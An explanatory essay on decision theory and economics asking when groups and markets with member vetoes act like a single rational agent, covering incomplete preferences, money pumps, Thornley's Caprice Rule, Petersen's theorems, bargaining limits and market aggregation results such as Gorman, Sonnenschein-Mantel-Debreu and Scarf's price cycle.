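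Jesse Richardson, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a gain on average can look like a loss in a particular case. Suppose chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni come three times as often as chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. To make the friends gain anchovy as often as they give it up, John always gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni with a probability of one third. If one offer of each kind then arrives, the friends swap mushroom for anchovy, but two times in three they refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Richardson counts this as missing a sure gain. David would disagree, because he likes anchovy best, but John is now worse off than if he had never signed the agreement.

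Richardson also noted that a complete ranking isn't enough to make a group an expected utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell's proof assigns utilities to pizzas that are certain, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of lotteries that also satisfies independence. Richardson suspected that the commitments that restore completeness might lead the group to violate independence. That would happen if John and David came to value their coin toss for its fairness and so preferred it to either result, like the people who would rather toss for a cake than give it to either of them.

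### Why each member would rather keep the veto

Whenever the contract changes which pizza the friends get, one of them would like his veto back. The temptation to take back a veto can be strong enough to stop members from ever giving theirs up, even when all of them would gain from doing so.

Suppose a coin decides whether Ann and Bob start with plan A or plan B. Plan A is worth $10 to Ann and nothing to Bob, and plan B is the reverse. A sponsor then offers them $1 each to switch plans. Before the toss, each must choose whether to veto any move away from their favourite. The table gives Ann's expected payoff and then Bob's.

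| | Bob gives up his veto | Bob keeps his veto |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives up her veto | $6.00, $6.00 | $0.50, $10.50 |
| Ann keeps her veto | $10.50, $0.50 | $5.00, $5.00 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann does better by keeping her veto, and the same is true of Bob. So both keep their vetoes and each expects $5, though each would expect $6 if both gave them up. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whichever way the coin lands, one of them would lose a favourite plan without the vetoes, so they both gain from giving them up only if they judge the policy before they know where they will start.

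An enforceable contract solves the problem if the penalty for using a veto exceeds the $9 that the veto saves. Repeated play can also solve it. Suppose Ann and Bob play many rounds and will both go back to vetoing for good if either breaks the agreement. Using a veto then gains a member $9 at once but costs them an expected $1 in every later round, so the agreement holds if they expect at least nine more rounds. Fewer rounds are needed if their tastes are more similar. If each person's favourite plan were worth only $3 more to them than the other plan, two more rounds would be enough. If it were worth less than $1 more, neither would want to veto the switch.

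Computer programs can also cooperate by reading each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a program that McAfee proposed in 1984, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate even in a single round, and neither can gain by submitting something else. But two programs that differ by one harmless character would defect against each other, and nothing in the game ensures that the players choose the same program. Committee members can't inspect one another this way, though knowing each other for a long time may give them some of the same assurance.

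Giving up vetoes can also create a money pump, a danger that keeping them avoids. John and David could have given up the opposite pair of vetoes, with John accepting moves from pepperoni to anchovy and David accepting moves from anchovy to mushroom. Either promise alone would be safe. With both in place, a dealer could take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both still prefer, then to anchovy and back to mushroom, charging a small fee each time.

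A group that leaves gaps in its ranking misses sure gains, but filling them carelessly can create cycles. Ten options make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a large organisation whose departments strike deals separately, one pair at a time, may have good reason to leave some vetoes in place until someone can check whether the deals are consistent.

### Different forecasts, short sight and permanent losses

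John and David's contract also depends on which offers they each expect. With the published utilities, John gains if he expects moves from anchovy to pepperoni to happen more than half as often as moves from mushroom to anchovy. David gains if he expects the first kind of move to happen less than twice as often as the second. They can both gain by signing even if their expectations differ somewhat, but if they differ too much, no contract will satisfy both. Suppose John thinks offers of pepperoni for anchovy are an eighth as common as offers of anchovy for mushroom, while David thinks they are equally common. John will sign only if David gives up his veto more than four times as often as John does, but David will sign only if he gives it up less than twice as often as John.

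Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might save the deal. David could agree to pay John if few pepperoni offers arrive, and John could agree to pay David if many do. Each would be insured against the outcome he fears and would think the terms favourable. The payments would make later influence depend on whose forecast was right, as with the robot that gave the cake to whoever had predicted its colour.

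The members plan ahead when they sign a contract but, oddly, then judge each pizza only by its topping. A member with foresight might accept a mushroom pizza despite disliking it, because vegetarians nearby will swap a sausage pizza for it. Wentworth and Lorell respond by replacing each pizza's utility with its value as a step towards later pizzas. That value changes as time runs out or as the friends learn how many vegetarians there are, so the contract has to be a policy for different circumstances instead of a fixed ranking of toppings.

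Thornley argued that members who foresee the offers may be able to take the sure gain by choosing a different decision rule, without completing their preferences. Members who don't foresee them will never know what they missed, so they have no motive to change. Wentworth and Lorell can answer that someone else, such as a designer, might do the planning, or that natural selection might favour groups whose preferences are more complete. Richardson thinks even agents with cyclic preferences need this kind of outside pressure to change, because a short-sighted agent that pays for a cycle of trades gets what it wants at every step and so has no clear reason to reform itself. These replies preserve the prediction that groups will become more consistent, but only where a far-sighted designer or a selective environment drives the change, rather than the members' own wish to do better.

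Irreversible changes cause a different difficulty. John accepts anchovy because he may get pepperoni later, a reason he would lose if anchovy were permanent. One defence is that a gap does no harm if nobody can ever make the offers that would reveal it. For example, if nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, a utility function that ranks mushroom and anchovy equally, below pepperoni, fits everything the friends will do.

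The defence works for pizza but not for two castaways whose rescue boat has room for one. Each would veto a plan to rescue the other. A contract to draw lots would be better for both than staying on the island. But the loser would gain nothing by honouring it and, being about to die, would face no punishment from a court or in a future round. The castaways may well fight for the seat, and the outcome would then depend on their strength rather than on any ranking they could have agreed on.

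### What bargaining costs

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase gave the classic reason for optimism about deals of this kind. His example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose that keeping more cattle would earn the rancher $300 and destroy $200 of the farmer's crops. If the farmer can veto the extra cattle, the rancher can buy consent for, say, $250. Without a veto, the farmer would pay at most $200 to keep the cattle away, and the rancher would refuse. So the rancher keeps the extra cattle whether or not the farmer has a veto. If they would destroy $400 of crops instead, the rancher would not keep them in either case.

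The veto affects who pays whom, but the outcome is always the one with the higher total value in money. A group that bargained like this over everything would therefore have a complete ranking. The result assumes that bargaining is free and that what people are willing to pay doesn't depend on how rich the veto makes them. Coase considered free bargaining very unrealistic.

If the rancher and the farmer need a lawyer who charges $150, the $100 they could gain from the extra cattle is not worth pursuing, and whoever has the legal right gets their way. So we should expect a group to fill the gaps in its ranking where the stakes are high and leave many of the others. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who think that markets don't act as a single agent. If those economists are right, they argue, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.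 Part of the answer may be that many of those contracts would cost more to design, explain and enforce than they would bring in.

In larger groups, many members never deal with each other directly. For example, a factory may pollute a river used by people it has never met. *Contractual Chains* proves that such people can still reach an efficient outcome when each can sign contracts only with their neighbours in a network, as long as a chain of neighbours connects everyone. The members need several rounds to make and revise their contracts, and they use assurance contracts, which take effect only if others sign too, with penalties for cancelling. Everyone must also be able to verify what the others did, and an outside authority must enforce the payments. Even under these rules, the same people might settle into a worse outcome.

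### What members hide from each other

Bargaining can fail even when it costs nothing, because members know things about themselves that others don't. Suppose Bob wants a change that Ann can veto. His gain and her loss are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and each of them knows only their own amount. Bob has a reason to understate his gain to pay Ann less, and Ann has a reason to exaggerate her loss to get more.

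Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the possible gains and losses overlap in this way, no procedure can close every worthwhile deal while also leaving both sides free to walk away, making honesty their best policy, and using no outside money. Roughly, to make honesty the best policy, the procedure must give each person the whole gain that their participation creates. Since the deal needs both people, each of them creates all of the gain. The procedure would therefore have to pay out twice what the deal produces, which would require outside money.

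For Ann and Bob, the best procedure that needs no subsidy closes a deal only when Bob's gain exceeds Ann's loss by at least $25. They could do this by each writing down a sealed price and trading at the midpoint if Bob's price is at least as high as Ann's. Suppose Bob would gain $60 and Ann would lose $40. In the equilibrium that produces this result, Bob writes $48.33 and Ann writes $51.67, so they miss a deal worth $20. Overall, they miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals. The missed deals are the least valuable ones, so Ann and Bob still get about 84% of the total possible gain.

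John and David's contract partly avoids this problem. Each knows that the other prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and keeping the chance of anchovy unchanged guarantees that both gain, however strong their preferences are. The theorem matters more when a member can't tell whether any gain exists, or can lie about their ranking as well as its strength. John and David may still haggle, since John wants p close to ¼ and David wants it close to 1. Each could pretend that he would rather have no deal than accept the other's figure.

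Members could do better if they could prove what they know. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agents that can commit to revealing their private information if others reveal theirs. It gives conditions under which they can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, and describes programs that could carry out such commitments. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, whose bargainers can make claims but can't verify them. Two firms might open their accounts to each other on these terms, but John would find it harder to prove how strongly he dislikes anchovy.

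## Does a group lose anything by leaving its ranking incomplete?

Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that John and David missed out on a better pizza because of their vetoes, not because of the gaps in their ranking. A group can leave options unranked and still avoid every loss it foresees if it judges whole sequences of trades instead of one trade at a time. The dispute arose over whether gaps in an AI's preferences could make it indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down.

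### What the theorems assume

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked a number of well-known theorems and found none that proves an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility, though many writers have cited them for this claim.

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses.
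- Dutch book arguments show that an agent can lose money for certain if its beliefs break the laws of probability. They put no limits on its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it covers only agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

One critic replied with a short theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch from one state to another. If no series of switches that ends where it began can make this agent pay, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof, but the theorem assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences. The two then disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had overlooked this assumption or had not bothered to mention it.

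### Two money pumps and the Caprice Rule

The case for completeness therefore rests on particular money pumps, and two short ones matter most. In a single-souring pump, the agent starts with one option, can swap it for a second that it doesn't rank against the first, and can then swap the second for a worse version of the first. In a single-sweetening pump, the last swap is for a better version of the first. John and David's pizzas allow both pumps, because the friends agree that pepperoni beats mushroom but not on where anchovy belongs.

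| | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| They start with | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| First offer | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Second offer, if they accept the first | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Result if either friend can veto a trade | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Result if either friend can approve a trade | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Results the Caprice Rule allows | Pepperoni or anchovy | Pepperoni or anchovy |

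With vetoes, the friends avoid ending up worse off in the souring pump but miss the better pizza in the sweetening pump. If either friend could approve a trade alone, they would get the better pizza in the sweetening pump. But in the souring pump, David would approve the swap to anchovy, John would approve the swap to mushroom, and both would end up worse off.

Thornley's Caprice Rule avoids both results. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that at least one of its utility functions ranks higher and none ranks lower, then chooses freely among the rest. John and David have one utility function each, and both rank pepperoni above mushroom, so they can't end up with mushroom in either pump. In the souring pump, they may keep the pepperoni, or take the anchovy and stop. In the sweetening pump, they must accept the anchovy, and may then keep it or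 swap it for pepperoni.

Following such a rule never requires an agent to choose an option it likes less than another available one, as long as its preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent turned down X to get a choice between Y and Z. The rule would force a bad choice only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. The agent would then have to take Z, because the rule excludes Y. But by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

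In a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues against sticking to an earlier plan as a way to avoid money pumps. The usual objection is that an agent with cyclic preferences must at some point follow its plan and choose an option it likes less than another available one. Thornley answers that an agent with incomplete preferences never has to do this, because it uses the plan only to choose between options it doesn't rank.

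But the rule suits one person better than it suits a group. In the sweetening pump, John and David may stop at anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom they started with. He has reason to agree only to the plan that ends with pepperoni. Once they hold the anchovy, though, David would rather keep it, so John needs a binding promise from him. This promise can be much narrower than the contract Wentworth and Lorell propose, because it covers only one sequence of offers. The friends remain free to disagree about anchovy next time.

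### When nobody knows which offers will come

Thornley argues that we shouldn't expect money pumps to make agents complete their preferences. An agent that foresees the offers can avoid any loss by following the Caprice Rule, and one that doesn't foresee them has no motive to change. Missing a gain it couldn't foresee is like not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead and still not know what it will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they may not know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley would have them treat the anchovy as a gamble. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is above 50%, both friends expect to gain by accepting the anchovy and planning to swap it for pepperoni, so the Caprice Rule requires them to accept. If the chance is 40%, John expects a utility of 1.8 from this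 plan, compared with 2 from keeping the mushroom. David expects 2.6, compared with 1. The group then has no preference and can do either.

Refusing may still look wasteful at 40%, since accepting leads either to pepperoni, which the group prefers to mushroom, or to anchovy, which it doesn't rank against mushroom. But Thornley showed that cycles arise if an agent always takes a gamble that might turn out better and can't turn out to be something it ranks lower. We can see how with a traveller from Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar*, who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. Suppose $10 more or less wouldn't settle the matter, and a coin decides the two gambles below.

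| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Scuba | Scuba | Scuba |
| First gamble | Scuba, minus $10 | Safari, plus $10 |
| Safari | Safari | Safari |
| Second gamble | Safari, minus $10 | Scuba, plus $10 |

The tempting principle implies that the traveller should prefer scuba to the first gamble, because scuba is better than the gamble's outcome on heads and unranked against its outcome on tails. For similar reasons, the traveller should prefer the first gamble to the safari, the safari to the second gamble, and the second gamble to scuba. These preferences form a cycle, so an agent with gaps in its ranking has to reject the principle and sometimes decline gambles like the anchovy one.

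It is less clear what should replace it. Suppose the coin decides which of two sealed envelopes holds the scuba voucher and which holds the safari voucher. Someone then adds $10 to the left envelope, so it offers the same chance of each holiday as the right one, plus $10. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the traveller doesn't prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right. Some philosophers conclude that the traveller need not prefer the left envelope, while *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the traveller must.

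A group with an incomplete ranking can prefer a gamble to a sure thing without preferring any of the gamble's outcomes to it. Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about their expected winnings, and they can either take $5 each or toss a coin, with the winner getting $12 and the loser nothing. Both prefer the toss, which is worth $6 to each of them. But the group doesn't prefer either result of the toss to $5 each, because the loser would rather have had the $5. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that rules this out by requiring that an agent prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. If an agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, they can't satisfy both this axiom and independence. A group that takes a gamble whenever all its members expect to gain satisfies independence,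 so it will sometimes violate the axiom. Planning ahead doesn't solve this problem, and the loser of the toss will have a reason to back out.

### Petersen's theorems

Thornley gave a short proof for a case with three possible results and argued that his rule also works in larger, more realistic cases. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works in general. It extends Strong Maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent discards every option that it ranks below another, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans and adds a way to break ties. Among the plans acceptable now, the agent may not pick one that ranked below another plan when that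 other plan was still open.

An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Its preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. How far the guarantee extends depends on what the agent knows.

- **Certainty.** If the agent knows every offer in advance, it never ends up with something it ranks below another result it could have reached.
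- **Uncertainty.** If it knows the chances of each offer, the same is true of the gambles its plans lead to. An agent that makes a fresh plan at every step needs one further condition, that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices and plans around them doesn't need this condition.
- **Unawareness.** If offers arrive that the agent had never thought of, it may find that it has already turned down the way to the best one. This can happen to an agent with complete preferences too.

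Unforeseen offers can also make the agent behave as if it had filled a gap in its preferences. Suppose the traveller turns down a safari with $10 and takes the scuba holiday, and then someone unexpectedly offers a plain safari in exchange. The traveller has no preference between the two holidays, but accepting would leave them with something worse than the safari with $10 they turned down. So the traveller refuses, just as someone who preferred scuba would.

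Petersen proved that this has a limit. If the surprise offers only bring new routes to options the agent already knew about, the agent fills no gaps in its ranking. If they bring new options, we can sort all the options into classes so that the agent ranks any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The best option in each class never ranks below anything the agent has turned down, so the rule never excludes it. For example, if scuba, safari and skiing holidays each come with a bonus of up to $100, the choice between the three packages with the full $100 bonus stays open however many offers the traveller has refused.

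The limit applies only if the options divide neatly into such classes, and many don't. If a safari with $5,000 beats a plain scuba holiday, it belongs in a class with both plain holidays, even though the traveller can't rank the two plain holidays against each other. John and David's full menu has the same problem, because both rank sausage above everything else. Petersen also left out cases where surprise offers and chance events occur together.

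### Whether the gaps last

Wentworth mainly objected that an agent following the Caprice Rule gradually completes its preferences anyway. Each time it turns down an option, it commits to refusing anything worse than that option, even if it doesn't rank the worse option against what it already has. Thornley agreed that this happens but thought the process might never finish. The agent acts as if its preferences were complete only after it has turned down, for every pair of options it doesn't rank, something better than one of the two.

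Wentworth similarly objected to Petersen that an agent which settles on a plan at the start completes its preferences at the first step, and from then on behaves as if it had whichever complete preferences fit the plan. Petersen's article had already described a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen added that an agent with incomplete preferences might choose differently if it faced the same options again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a preference.

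Petersen is right about the mule, which doesn't mind which plan it picks, but Wentworth's objection is stronger when applied to a group. John and David care which plan they settle on, and if it ends with anchovy, John loses as much as he would if the group had ranked anchovy first. Petersen noted that a single agent with gaps in its ranking differs from a group of members, and counted collusion between members as a major difficulty in keeping a group's gaps.

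The theorems settle the original question by showing that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without following dominated strategies. But Petersen's argument that the agent doesn't complete its preferences when it knows the possible offers is conceptual, and no theorem shows that an agent would want to keep its gaps. Thornley admits that it may have no reason to, since an agent that comes to prefer scuba to safari will never choose anything that it now ranks lower. But the philosopher Timothy L. Williamson argues that filling one gap can change an agent's choices between other options in ways that look bad to it now.

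### An incentive is not a process

That leaves Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that a designer or natural selection might fill the gaps. Thornley argued that even a far-sighted designer can't always reduce the chance of a dominated result. Suppose a short-sighted traveller must choose between scuba and safari and will face one of two pumps, each with a 50% chance. In the first, anyone who picks the safari can later swap it for scuba with $10. In the second, anyone who picks scuba can later swap it for a safari with $10. The traveller gets a dominated result by picking scuba in the first pump or the safari in the second. If p is the chance of picking scuba, the chance of a dominated result is

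0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first pump had a 60% chance, a designer could make the traveller always pick the safari, which would reduce the chance of a dominated result to 40%. To reduce it any further, the designer would have to give the traveller foresight.

This example understates what a designer can do, because it covers only the chance of a dominated result, not how good the results are. Suppose the traveller picks each holiday half the time and never swaps. A designer could make the traveller accept every swap that comes with $10. The chance of a dominated result would still be 50%, and so would the chance of each holiday, but half the time the traveller would have an extra $10. John and David's randomised contract produces the same kind of gain. Here the gain comes from making the traveller treat the two holidays as equally good, which closes the gap in the traveller's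 ranking.

For reasons like this, outside pressure may favour complete preferences even if Thornley is right about the agents themselves. An agent that uses his rule must also remember what it has turned down, which could be difficult for a committee whose members keep changing. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works as a way to predict behaviour, whether or not an agent decides by calculating expected utilities.

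Bales finds a different weak point, the continuity axiom. Someone who would pay a penny to avoid any risk, however tiny, of a terrible outcome violates this axiom. But no series of trades guarantees them a loss, since each penny buys a reduction in risk. So an agent could fill every gap in its ranking, avoid every sure loss and still not maximise expected utility.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms, including completeness and continuity, as requirements of rationality. If he is right, a group with gaps in its ranking has a reason to fill them, but the gaps will remain until someone acts on that reason. AI Impacts concludes that the threat of loss pushes agents towards consistency, though perhaps so weakly that it often makes no difference. Its example of waste is a company that rotates between three chief executives with different views. One week the company tries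 to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. Everyone involved might do better with a single strategy, but the company will go on wasting money until a board imposes one or a competitor drives it out of business. A board will probably choose the strategy it likes best, so the company may become consistent without serving the aims of any of the three executives.

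A process that makes agents more capable might not turn them into expected utility maximisers. The forum post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* uses "VNM-agent" for an agent that always maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function. It suggests that this may be only one of several stable forms. Its tentative example of another such form is an economy, which has no fixed utility function because its participants gain and lose money and influence.

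An economy can also violate independence. Suppose a farmer hears that a flood is possible and spends her savings on a flood wall. If no flood comes, she has less to spend on everything else, so the economy's output in a dry year depends on whether a flood had seemed possible. Even so, economies tend to get better over time at producing what people will pay for. The post's author knows of no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from thieves and invaders, but also knows of none showing how an expected utility maximiser could stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

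## When does a market behave like one rational buyer?

Anyone in a market can refuse a trade, so a market is a large group of members with vetoes. But economists often treat a market as one buyer with consistent preferences. They call this imagined buyer a representative agent if its choices would match the market's total demand. Whether a market has a representative agent depends more on how its members' spending changes when wealth moves between them than on how sensible the members are.

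### The same prices with different owners

Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers and Bob keeps two thirds of his in mushrooms, whatever the prices. So Alice ranks her holdings by peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob ranks his by peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms.

Suppose one pepper trades for one mushroom, and an outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Soares used a similar offer in his argument with Wentworth. In the table, one of the market's two traders owns almost everything and so decides for the market. The scores count both goods in thousands.

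| Who is rich | Holdings now | Holdings after the trade | Score now | Score after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 65,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | 32,000 | 42,250 | Accepts |
| Bob | 10,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 35,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | 4,000 | 3,500 | Refuses |

Someone who saw only the price could not predict how many peppers the market would hold. *Why Subagents?* describes the distribution of wealth as a hidden variable that makes the market path-dependent. If a few good years for pepper growers make Alice rich and the old price then returns, the market will hold more peppers than before, though nobody's tastes have changed.

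Soares replied that we should describe the options more fully. A market can sensibly treat "Alice gains 25,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 25,000 peppers" as different outcomes, which leaves nothing hidden. But Alice and Bob will never agree to move wealth from one to the other for nothing, so the fuller list contains many pairs that the market doesn't rank.

### When it doesn't matter who is rich

In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when we can ignore the distribution of wealth. A market has the same representative agent however its members divide their wealth only if, at any given prices, they would all spend an extra dollar in the same way. In symbols, member i with wealth wᵢ buys

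aᵢ(p) + b(p) · wᵢ

of each good at prices p. The first term can differ between members, but b(p) must be the same for all of them. A dollar that moves from one member to another then reduces one person's purchases by exactly as much as it increases the other's.

Alice and Bob fail this test. If $30 moves from Bob to Alice, she spends $20 of it on peppers, while he would have spent only $10. Most real markets probably fail it too, since a poor family may spend an extra dollar on food and a rich one may invest it.

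A weaker condition is enough if the division of wealth never changes. When Alice owns a share s of the total wealth, the market spends (1 + s)/3 of it on peppers, which is 50% if wealth is equal and 60% if Alice owns 80%. For any fixed s, the market buys what a single buyer who spends that fraction on peppers would buy. If s changes, matching the market requires a buyer with different tastes.

### How strange total demand can be

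If wealth depends on prices, total demand can be very different from that of any rational buyer. Suppose Alice now grows 10 peppers and eats two peppers with every mushroom, while Bob picks 10 mushrooms and eats two mushrooms with every pepper. Each sells some of what they have to buy the other good.

| Price of a pepper, in mushrooms | Peppers Alice wants | Peppers Bob wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
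| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Total demand for peppers rises as they become more expensive. Bob cuts back, but the higher price makes Alice richer, and she eats more of her own crop.

In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that almost any pattern is possible. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is the amount people want of each good minus the amount there is. If everyone in a market is rational, total excess demand must have three properties:

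- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Economists call this Walras's law.

Conversely, the theorem shows that for any rule with these properties, we can construct a market of rational buyers whose total excess demand follows the rule over any range of prices in which no good becomes almost free compared with the others. The market needs no more buyers than there are goods.

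Whoever invents such a market can choose everyone's tastes and possessions to fit the rule, so the theorem doesn't show that real markets behave this strangely. It also assumes that we can see only prices and totals. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that if we can also see how much each member owns, some patterns of prices and possessions are impossible for rational buyers. The theorem does rule out an argument that economists would have liked to make, that a market must have orderly demand because its members do.

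### A weighted sum whose weights are wealth

Even these markets maximise something, in a sense. In a complete market, members can trade claims on every possible future event. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that the result of this trade maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's consistent group also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but its weights stay fixed.

In Negishi's result, a member's weight is 1 divided by the utility they would get from one more dollar. Everyone buys each good until another dollar spent on it would bring them the same utility as another dollar spent on anything else. If we multiply each member's utility by their weight and add up the results, an extra pepper raises the total by the same amount whoever gets it, so moving peppers between members can't raise the total. Rich people usually gain little from another dollar, so they usually have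 large weights.

If we measure utility by the logarithm of the scores in the first example, Alice's and Bob's weights are proportional to their wealth. The table shows what each of them holds when the market contains 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms.

| Alice's wealth | Alice holds | Bob holds | Mushrooms per pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Bob's | 40 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 40 mushrooms | 1 |
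| Twice Bob's | 48 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 12 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 1.25 |

The totals are the same in both rows, but the market's preferences differ. If an outsider offers a pepper for 1.1 mushrooms, the market refuses when wealth is equal and accepts when Alice is twice as rich, so no single ranking of the totals fits both choices.

An outsider could profit from this if the wealth kept moving back and forth. They could sell the market a pepper for 1.2 mushrooms whenever Alice was twice as rich as Bob and buy it back for 1.05 whenever the two were equally rich, gaining 0.15 mushrooms each time. This is a money pump for the market as a whole, though every trade benefits the person who makes it.

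If Alice and Bob saw these swings coming, they could make the same profit by storing mushrooms, or they could insure each other. A complete market lets them buy all the insurance they want at the start. If they also agree about the odds, their weights never change after that, and the market carries out one consistent plan whatever happens. But those weights depend on the wealth they brought and the prices they faced. A tax on peppers before the first trade would have led to different weights and a different plan, so we can't know the market's collective preference before we know who owns what.

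### Prices that go round for ever

Negishi's result describes a market already in equilibrium, where prices are such that people want to buy exactly as much as there is. In 1874, Léon Walras suggested how a market might reach that point. An auctioneer calls out a price for each good, and everyone reports how much they would buy or sell. The auctioneer then raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and calls again. Nobody trades until supply equals demand for every good. Walras called this process *tâtonnement*, French for groping.

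It fails for the pepper grower and the mushroom picker who eat their food in fixed proportions. Their market balances at a price of one mushroom per pepper, but if the auctioneer starts slightly above that, they want more peppers than there are. Raising the price increases the shortage, so the price keeps rising. If the auctioneer starts slightly below the balancing price, the price falls towards zero.

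In 1960 Herbert Scarf found a market with three people and three goods in which prices neither settle nor diverge. Each person starts with one unit of one good.

| Person | Owns | Wants, in equal amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 1 | Goods 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Good 2 | Goods 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Good 3 | Goods 3 and 1 |

The market balances only when all three prices are equal. Suppose good 1 costs 2 and the others cost 1. Person 1 is now rich and buys ⅔ of a unit of good 2, while person 2 keeps ½, so people want 7/6 units of good 2 and there is only one. They want only 5/6 of a unit of good 3. The auctioneer raises the price of good 2 and lowers the price of good 3. Person 2 soon becomes rich and bids up good 3, which makes person 3 rich. The high price passes from good 1 to good 2 to good 3 and back to good 1.

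We can prove that the prices never stop changing. If each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, the sum of the squares of the prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal, as they are in equilibrium. A market that starts with unequal prices has a smaller product, and because that product stays constant, the market can never reach equilibrium.

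Real markets rarely have an auctioneer of this kind. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) calls Walras's procedure a fiction and argues that competitive markets work better than it suggests. But Scarf's cycle doesn't depend entirely on the auctioneer. In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and two colleagues gave laboratory participants the tastes and possessions from Scarf's model and let them trade directly with each other. Average prices circled the equilibrium from one trading period to the next, as the model predicts. When the experimenters changed who owned what so that the model predicted convergence, prices converged.

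### Buyers who choose at random

Rational buyers can therefore add up to a disorderly market, and in 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that buyers with no preferences can add up to an orderly one. In his model, as *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* explains, each buyer spends their whole income on a combination of goods picked at random, with every affordable combination equally likely.

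Suppose each buyer has $100 to divide between apples and other things. If apples cost $1, a buyer ends up with anywhere from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. If the price rises to $2, nobody can afford more than 50, and the average falls to 25. Demand falls because the higher price removes some of the options, whatever the buyers are thinking.

The price rise also makes the buyers poorer, but they buy fewer apples on average even if we compensate them for this. Peck (2004) describes Becker's conclusion as one about compensated demand, which leaves out the effect of being poorer. If we raise each buyer's income to $150, they can still afford the old average of 50 apples and $50 of other things. They now buy between 0 and 75 apples, and the average is 37.5, still below 50.

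A single buyer who chooses at random is inconsistent, and one in four such buyers will buy more apples at $2 than they did at $1. In a large group, these random differences average out. With 10,000 buyers, the average number of apples bought per person will usually be within half an apple of 50.

The crowd comes closer to being one rational buyer than Alice and Bob do. On average it spends half its income on apples at every price, like a person who always splits their budget equally. It also passes Gorman's test, because a random buyer spends an average of 50 cents of each extra dollar on apples, however rich they are. Becker's market therefore has a representative agent, which is more rational than any individual buyer in the market.

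Becker's buyers take the price as given, but somebody has to set it. Econlib recounts that the economist Israel Kirzner replied, also in 1962, that a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone just accepts the going price, and that at least some people have to act with a purpose.

### Bidders with zero intelligence

Sunder found evidence against Kirzner's view while teaching a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. His students wrote programs to trade against each other and asked him to enter one of his own. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code that bid at random. When they filled a market with 12 copies of it, the copies made nearly all the gains available, so the two suspected a bug and spent months looking for it.

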